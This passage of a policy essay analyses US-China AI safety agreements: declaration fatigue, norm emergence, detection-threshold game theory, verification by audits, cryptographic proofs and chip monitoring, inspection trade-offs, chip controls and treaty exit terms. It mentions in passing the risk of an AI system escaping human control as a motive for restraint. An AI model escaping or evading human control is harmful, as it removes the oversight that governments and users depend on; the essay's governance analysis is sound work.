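The promises that governments kept were to meet, do research or set up a body, which are all easy to do and easy to check. The aim they missed would have required them to say which models were too dangerous. None of the commitments in the table clearly required either power to stop something it was already doing. The 2015 promise on trade secrets had weaknesses, but it did specify an act that both governments had to avoid.

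This makes it hard to test whether suspicion of the promoters has led to cheating, because so far there has been very little to cheat on. Suspicion may have kept the texts weak when they were drafted, but governments also had plenty of other reasons to avoid firm limits on a technology they all wanted.

### Do repeated declarations wear out?

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that these texts are worse than useless. When governments keep issuing declarations without enforcing them, each declaration becomes less persuasive, just as each banknote loses value when a central bank prints too many. In his version of Aesop's fable, the wolf is real every time, but people stop listening because they learn that nobody will do anything about it.

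He expects this to get worse by itself. Audiences tire of hearing every summit called historic, and they become sceptical of other institutions too. Companies and governments see that signing requires nothing of them and refusing is awkward, so they sign and change little. Politicians can point to the declarations as progress, which reduces the pressure on them to pass laws. Mantilla found something similar in the talks on conventional weapons, where the superpowers accepted a weak treaty to quiet their critics.

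The obvious reply is that firm rules often begin as vague ones. Floridi accepts this, and helped to draft some of the non-binding principles that influenced the EU's AI Act. European data protection law also followed decades of voluntary guidelines. He therefore distinguishes declarations that lead towards binding rules from those that take their place, and suggests four signs of the better kind:

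1. The text has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing it.
2. It says that it is preparing for a binding agreement, and by when.
3. It gives particular duties to particular parties.
4. It requires some monitoring or reporting.

He judges that the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts all substitute for binding rules, and he finds none of the four signs in the New Delhi text. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's AI principles because OECD members already had a system for reviewing one another.

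Floridi does not apply his test to the agreements between the United States and China, but the incident channel would do fairly well on it. The September statements set a date for the next exchange, name the two governments responsible, and imply that each will report something to the other, although they don't mention a binding agreement. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, names the two parties but meets none of the other criteria.

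Floridi's account is plausible, but he has not measured whether people take the newer declarations less seriously than the older ones. His best evidence comes from technology companies, whose voluntary codes between 2004 and 2019 achieved little before European law replaced them. The American refusal to sign the Paris statement also doesn't fit his theory very well, because a government that thought the statement was empty could have signed and ignored it. Vance evidently thought the statement still mattered enough to reject, or at least that rejecting it would please people at home. The decline Kraus describes looks more like governments changing their minds about regulation than audiences losing patience with summits.

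Floridi says evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. Three years is too short to tell. After 1945, it took twelve years to create an international agency for nuclear technology and twenty-three to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Floridi replies that AI develops much faster than nuclear weapons did, and that the most powerful states gain from keeping the rules scattered and weak. But he thinks rivals might manage narrow agreements on catastrophic risks, because they share an interest in avoiding those risks.

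The idea of human control may be an early example. In 2024 Biden and Xi applied it to nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the Chinese government applied it to AI in general, and in November Bessent applied it to major military action. The idea outlasted a change of American president, although Trump abandoned much of Biden's AI policy. It also became less precise as it spread, and if it becomes too broad, it might not require governments to do anything.

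### Where does AI stand in the norm life cycle?

On this evidence, most AI safety norms are still in emergence, the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. Many norm entrepreneurs promote them, but there are few specific rules that would make it clear to everyone what counts as a violation.

The New Delhi declaration attracted 88 countries and organisations, probably including more than a third of the world's states. That would put it past the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly, but the threshold means little here because the declaration requires nothing of the governments that joined, and most of them have no advanced AI to restrain. Some of them are also wary of stricter rules. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries, warned at the UN Security Council in September that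 measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

A better indicator is whether governments feel they have to explain why they depart from a norm, as American officials did over landmines in Korea. The Trump administration has often not felt that need on the testing and regulation of AI models. In Paris, Vance attacked the idea that safety should come first and made no excuses for American safety policy.

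The norm of human control over force is better established. The United States and China, the two states whose agreement matters most, have both endorsed it in some form, and neither claims a right to let machines start a war. Bessent said explicitly that competition with China would not affect it. But the norm has not been seriously tested, because neither country has yet had much to gain from removing humans from major decisions. That could change if AI becomes so much faster than human officers that waiting for a human decision could lose a battle.

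## What would make an AI safety agreement hold between rivals who distrust each other?

The United States and China have made each other few promises about AI that either would find hard to keep. An agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, would demand much more, and both would have reasons to cheat. The bans on germ weapons, chemical weapons and landmines offer some guidance, but AI is only partly like those weapons.

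| | Germ weapons | Chemical weapons | Landmines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to the promoter | Low | Low by 1991 | Low for most promoters | Very high |
| Civilian use | Wide, in medicine and biology | Wide, in the chemical industry | Almost none | Very wide |
| Ease of checking | Hard, and no inspectors | Fairly hard, but with inspectors | Stocks are easy to hide, use is harder to hide | Large data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to see |
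| Equality of obligations | Same for every member | Same for every member | Same for every member | No binding limits yet |
| Ease of exit | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, but not during a war | Nothing binding to leave |

The promoters of all three bans gave up weapons they could mostly do without. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it can do without AI.

AI is also far more central to business than these weapons ever were. The chemical weapons ban left nearly all of the chemical industry alone, while a limit on the most capable models would restrict some of the world's most valuable products. Private firms build those models and often understand them better than governments do, so governments would be making promises about other people's work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because its inspectors visit civilian plants, but few chemical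 companies depended on the substances it banned.

The technology also changes from month to month. Most proposals for an AI treaty limit the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Some researchers want to revise it every couple of months, which is much faster than treaty members usually work.

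In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies to explain why civilian uses make arms control difficult. They asked how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and businesses use each technology. Inspectors need to look closely when the two uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, a close look also exposes other secrets. Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology have both problems. Vaynman and Volpe place them in a "dead zone" where governments have reached almost no agreements. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Chemical weapons were easier to inspect because only specialised military units handled them.

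Frontier AI seems to belong in the dead zone, but the hardware it runs on may not. Large data centres are easy to spot, and few companies can make the most advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training and check compliance by tracking chips.

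### How likely must detection be?

A simple example with invented numbers shows how distrust raises the standard that checking has to meet. Suppose a government gains 10 if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses 30 if its rival catches it. If both governments comply, each gets 0. With a probability of detection $p$, cheating is worth on average

$$10(1-p) - 30p = 10 - 40p$$

This falls below 0 when $p$ is above 25 per cent, so a government that fully trusts its rival will comply once the rival has more than a one-in-four chance of catching it.

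Now suppose the government thinks its rival will cheat with probability $q$. Complying while the rival cheats costs 20, so complying is worth $-20q$ on average. Assume that a government's own cheating removes this loss of 20, because it keeps up with its rival, and that the gain of 10 and the penalty of 30 stay the same. Cheating is then still worth $10 - 40p$, and complying is better when

$$-20q > 10 - 40p$$

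$$40p > 10 + 20q$$

$$p > 0.25 + 0.5q$$

The threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent if $q$ is one half, and to 75 per cent if the government is certain that its rival will cheat.

Between 25 and 75 per cent, each government does best by complying if it expects the other to comply, and by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Suspicion of a promoter's motives could therefore destroy an agreement that would have held if the two countries had trusted each other. Above 75 per cent, each government does better by complying, whatever it expects the other to do.

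Larger penalties would help too. If a government lost 70 instead of 30 when its rival caught it, the threshold with $q$ at one half would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. But neither the United States nor China can easily punish the other, and the most obvious penalty, abandoning the agreement, also hurts the country that imposes it.

The assumption that cheating removes the loss of 20 fits a race in which the main danger is falling behind, but not the danger that an AI system escapes human control. A government can't protect itself from a rival's runaway system by building one of its own, so the loss of 20 applies whether or not it cheats. The loss therefore doesn't affect its choice, and the threshold stays at 25 per cent however suspicious the two sides are. Governments that mainly fear losing control of AI can therefore accept weaker verification than governments that mainly fear each other,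 which is another reason to help a rival study the risks for itself.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

The example leaves out false alarms, which can also damage an agreement. If a monitoring system often accused honest governments of cheating, they would have less reason to comply and more reason to ignore its warnings. In the 1970s the American and Soviet governments sorted out such mistakes in their private commission.

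### Three ways of checking

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They consider the three approaches complementary and say the methods vary in maturity. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published the paper on 24 November, and its authors include Chinese and Western researchers.

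Oversight-based verification relies on people, such as auditors who examine a company's records, test its models and question its staff. It is probably the form of verification closest to practical use, because auditing already exists in other industries and several governments have institutes that test AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit justifies. It recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including its security and unreleased models it uses internally. The proposal would require many more auditors, somebody to oversee them, and incentives for developers in other countries to take part.

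The tests are less mature than the practice of auditing. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A poor score on a test of biological knowledge is fairly reassuring, but a good score doesn't prove the model could help a beginner make a weapon. Two governments could look at the same results and disagree about whether a limit applied.

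Oversight also depends on access to people who will tell the truth. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports cannot replace outside checks, and suggests protecting whistleblowers so that employees can confirm or contradict their employer's claims. Such protection would probably work better in the United States than in China, where exposing a breach that the government wanted to hide would be much riskier for an employee.

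Proof-based verification uses mathematics to show that a computation took place as claimed. As Lawfare describes it, one country runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the result to another, which can confirm that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. In principle, a developer could prove that a model had passed a safety test without handing over the model. The approach also has support in China. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its data.

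The underlying cryptography is decades old, but applying it to an entire frontier training run is a much harder engineering problem. Even if engineers solve it, a developer's proof won't cover any computers it hasn't declared.

Infrastructure-based verification is meant to close that gap by monitoring the hardware. Inspectors could count chips, measure a data centre's power use, or record the traffic on its network cables. Locating the largest sites is feasible now, but working out what their chips are doing is much harder. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo lists claims that such a system might check, such as that a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 processors that records network traffic and repeats some of the computation to check the results.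 Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. Amodo sells its expertise in this field, so its optimism deserves some caution, and tests on a few racks don't show that the methods would work on a data centre that one government wants to hide from another.

Researchers agree more about the direction of progress than about how soon verification systems will be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford and other institutions, concludes that some agreements could use existing hardware and that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that verification is likely to be feasible,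 even if governments need it very soon, provided they have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate. It identifies several technical difficulties, including training spread across many sites and classifying what chips are doing when their owner wants to deceive. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, says that research must still advance significantly before states could be confident about compliance.

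In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these problems at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. But "a few years" is a long time for a technology that changes every month. A treaty signed soon would have to rely more on people visiting data centres, which raises a different problem.

### What else would inspectors learn?

In the worked example, better inspection always makes compliance more likely, but in practice governments often refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to confirm a country's compliance may also see things that would help its rival in a war or an arms race.

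In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The watched state will keep the agreement if

$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \geq \delta\lambda(W-V) - k$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where $\lambda$ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, $W$ is what the state could expect once it had the new weapons, $V$ is what it could expect if the agreement collapsed, and $k$ is the cost of arming. The left side is what the state risks by cheating. $S$ is the shared benefit of avoiding an arms race or a war, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The watched state loses that reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because the weapons then become obvious, or if the attempt fails but monitoring detects it, which happens with probability $\tau$. The discount factor $\delta$, slightly below 1, gives the future a little less weight than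 the present.

Better monitoring raises $\tau$ and makes compliance more attractive, so an agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring. But the trade-off sets a maximum. Beyond some point, the watching state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than comply. The watched state can foresee this, so it refuses to allow that much monitoring. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however great the temptation to cheat.

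Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would also have revealed how to reach Saddam. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

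Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The treaty signed in 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. The Americans had also designed a sensor for a factory exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the others made there.

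Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, what its customers are doing, or whether the armed forces use the same machines. A copy of the weights would be worth more than any of this, because whoever had it could run the model. Proof-based methods are attractive because, like the missile sensor, they would let inspectors check one fact while revealing little else. But someone would still have to make the hardware that records the evidence, and each government would worry that the other had hidden something in it.

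Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that progress on one of these problems can make another worse. AI could help inspectors find violations in a data centre's records, but the same analysis could extract secrets from them. Any remaining doubts would give opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more access. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

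Daley considers a less ambitious agreement that wouldn't limit AI development. The two countries would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that are difficult to alter, and a jointly run office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if the two didn't match. This would reduce the risk of surprise, and a government has less reason to hide a training run it is allowed to carry out. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first might still prefer secrecy. Daley notes that the leader, today the United States, would then have little incentive to take part.

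### Who should go first, and who should propose it?

A country promoting a safety norm can reduce suspicion by accepting a limit before it asks others to, since an insincere country would be less willing to do so. Defining equal restraint for AI is harder. Suppose both countries capped training at the size of the largest American run. If Chinese developers couldn't get enough chips to reach that size, the cap would restrain only the Americans while the Chinese caught up. A much lower cap would restrain both, but it would let American companies keep any lead they had in training methods. American senators would object to the high cap and Chinese officials would suspect the low one, even though each cap would set the same limit for both countries.

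Rules about conduct avoid some of this difficulty. Washington could require American companies to let outsiders test their models, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents, without waiting for Beijing. These rules would make American AI safer even if China did nothing, much as Nixon could give up germ weapons without a Soviet promise. They would also slow American companies somewhat, which is partly why they would be convincing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the two countries would share limited information about emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. This would require much less verification than a cap, but it would not stop either country from racing ahead.

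The proposal might also do better if it came from somebody else, given the backlash that Chaudoin and Lim found among people who distrusted the United States. A government such as Singapore, which already brings together AI researchers from both countries, could sponsor a text that neither power could easily dismiss as the other's idea. That might protect it from suspicion while governments decide whether to support it, but it would not change who gains from the terms.

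Third countries could also do some of the checking. Coe and Vaynman suggest a monitor that enters a country's sites and reports only whether the country is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides have to believe that the monitor is impartial and can keep secrets. China has a reason to doubt that, because inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity to verify agreements. Their help would be useful even in a two-country deal, because some of the chips that Chinese and American companies use are in other countries.

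Who develops the inspection equipment may matter more than who operates it. If Chinese and American engineers designed the sensors together and both tried to break them, each government could rely on its own experts to judge them. Each government could also justify a joint system to its public more easily than one built by the other side. Shih and colleagues include mutually trusted research among the next steps.

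### What would members get in return?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the international agencies for chemical weapons and nuclear energy both help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. An AI agreement could do the same by sharing safe applications. For most countries, this might be a better reason to join than the limits themselves. Members could also withdraw these benefits from a country that cheats, which would penalize it without force.

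If a member receives the weights of a powerful model as its benefit, nobody can take them back, and the member's engineers may be able to remove the safeguards. Access to a model that runs in somebody else's data centre is safer and easier to withdraw, but it leaves the recipient dependent on the supplier. Countries that already resent relying on American technology might not see this as much of a benefit.

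China has strong models of its own and would want something else, most obviously advanced chips.

### Should chip controls be part of the bargain?

Keeping chip controls out of safety talks lets the two governments cooperate without first settling their dispute over chips, as they did when they agreed on the incident channel. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, likewise argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

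Separation also protects safety talks from quarrels about trade. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the September summit also dealt with tariffs, coal and rare earths. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. China had restricted exports of its rare earths, which many industries need, the year before in response to American tariffs, so it has leverage too. If safety became part of this bargaining, either government could suspend the safety talks to pressure the other over something unrelated. Each would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it was giving up.

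The argument for using chip controls as leverage is that China wants chips, and the United States has little else to offer that would persuade it to accept a serious limit on AI. Washington could license more chips if China accepted monitoring, and perhaps require the chips to have monitoring equipment built in. It could then stop further sales if China cheated, which would give an agreement some of the enforcement it otherwise lacks.

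Under that plan, China would have to accept monitoring in exchange for relief from a restriction it considers illegitimate, which would seem to confirm that safety was a bargaining tool all along. The United States might also be unable to take the chips back once China had installed them. If the controls really protect American national security, lifting them in exchange for a promise would be reckless unless the promise did more for security than the controls did.

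Completely separating safety talks from technology competition isn't realistic either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that competition over AI hardware and other technology leaves any safety discussion vulnerable to doubts about intent. A Chinese negotiator will notice new chip controls even if they aren't on the agenda, especially if they take effect on the day the two presidents meet. The controls may also make a future agreement harder to verify, because they encourage China to make its own chips and smugglers to hide foreign ones. Both are harder for outsiders to count than chips from an established supplier.

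Whether to link a safety agreement to chip policy probably depends on what the agreement limits. Incident reports, shared tests and a rule that humans approve major military action require no change in chip policy, so linking them to it would gain little and add a reason for the agreement to fail. A cap on training computation, however, limits how chips are used. China is unlikely to agree to count and restrict its chips while the United States keeps the right to restrict them further at will. For a cap, both governments would need to write down which chip controls would change, what compliance that change would require, and what would reverse it.

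As a sensible first step, the Institute for Progress suggests using the existing dialogue to prepare verification measures together. Neither side would have to accept a limit yet, and both would find out whether the verification equipment worked before deciding what to offer in exchange.

### When should the limits end?

An agreement to limit AI has to specify when development could speed up again. In the workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mainly cover a single member leaving. A country that expects great benefits from AI is unlikely to sign a limit that might last forever, so Finke tries to work out what the conditions for ending one should be.

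The paper assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap the computation used in training, and that a government which breaks the cap suffers mainly a loss of reputation. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four standards, in order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition should be met only when the danger has really fallen.
2. Sovereignty: governments should keep enough freedom to change their minds.
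3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions should have worked before.

No condition for ending the limits does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. If the limits end only after a period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted them to continue could cause an incident, and a quiet period under the limits would be weak evidence of what would happen without them. Progress in safety research is the most accurate test, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke suggests that a council of experts might set specific research problems, though governments would be reluctant to let the council decide for them.

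Finke proposes imposing the limit first and settling the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, damage to society and AI that escapes control. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

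The delay would let researchers learn how the limits affected their work, and governments could sign without first resolving every scientific dispute. But it would postpone the hardest negotiation until the limits were about to expire. Any government that wanted to resume the race could then refuse both the proposed conditions and an extension. Suspicious members would expect this and might begin preparing well before the fifth year.

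Finke sets the notice period for withdrawal at four months because the fastest data centre construction so far took around that long. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to match its members and started building a data centre, a member that gave notice at that point could be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. About 70 per cent of the 86 treaties in a study that Finke cites have longer notice periods. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because of disputes over withdrawals from nuclear treaties.

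A short notice period is less reassuring between the United States and China. Either could prepare data centres and research teams while obeying the cap, then give notice and legally start a much larger training run four months later. The other might not have prepared. The naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which gave its members time to respond, but a battleship takes years to build and an AI model may take months to train.

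The landmine withdrawals suggest that if an AI agreement became hard to leave once a race had begun, a nervous government might leave at the first sign of one. A compromise would be to let a member exceed the cap temporarily if it produced evidence that another country had already done so, and to let the joint monitors watch both. That would give a threatened government an alternative to leaving, though it would work only if the monitors could establish the facts quickly.
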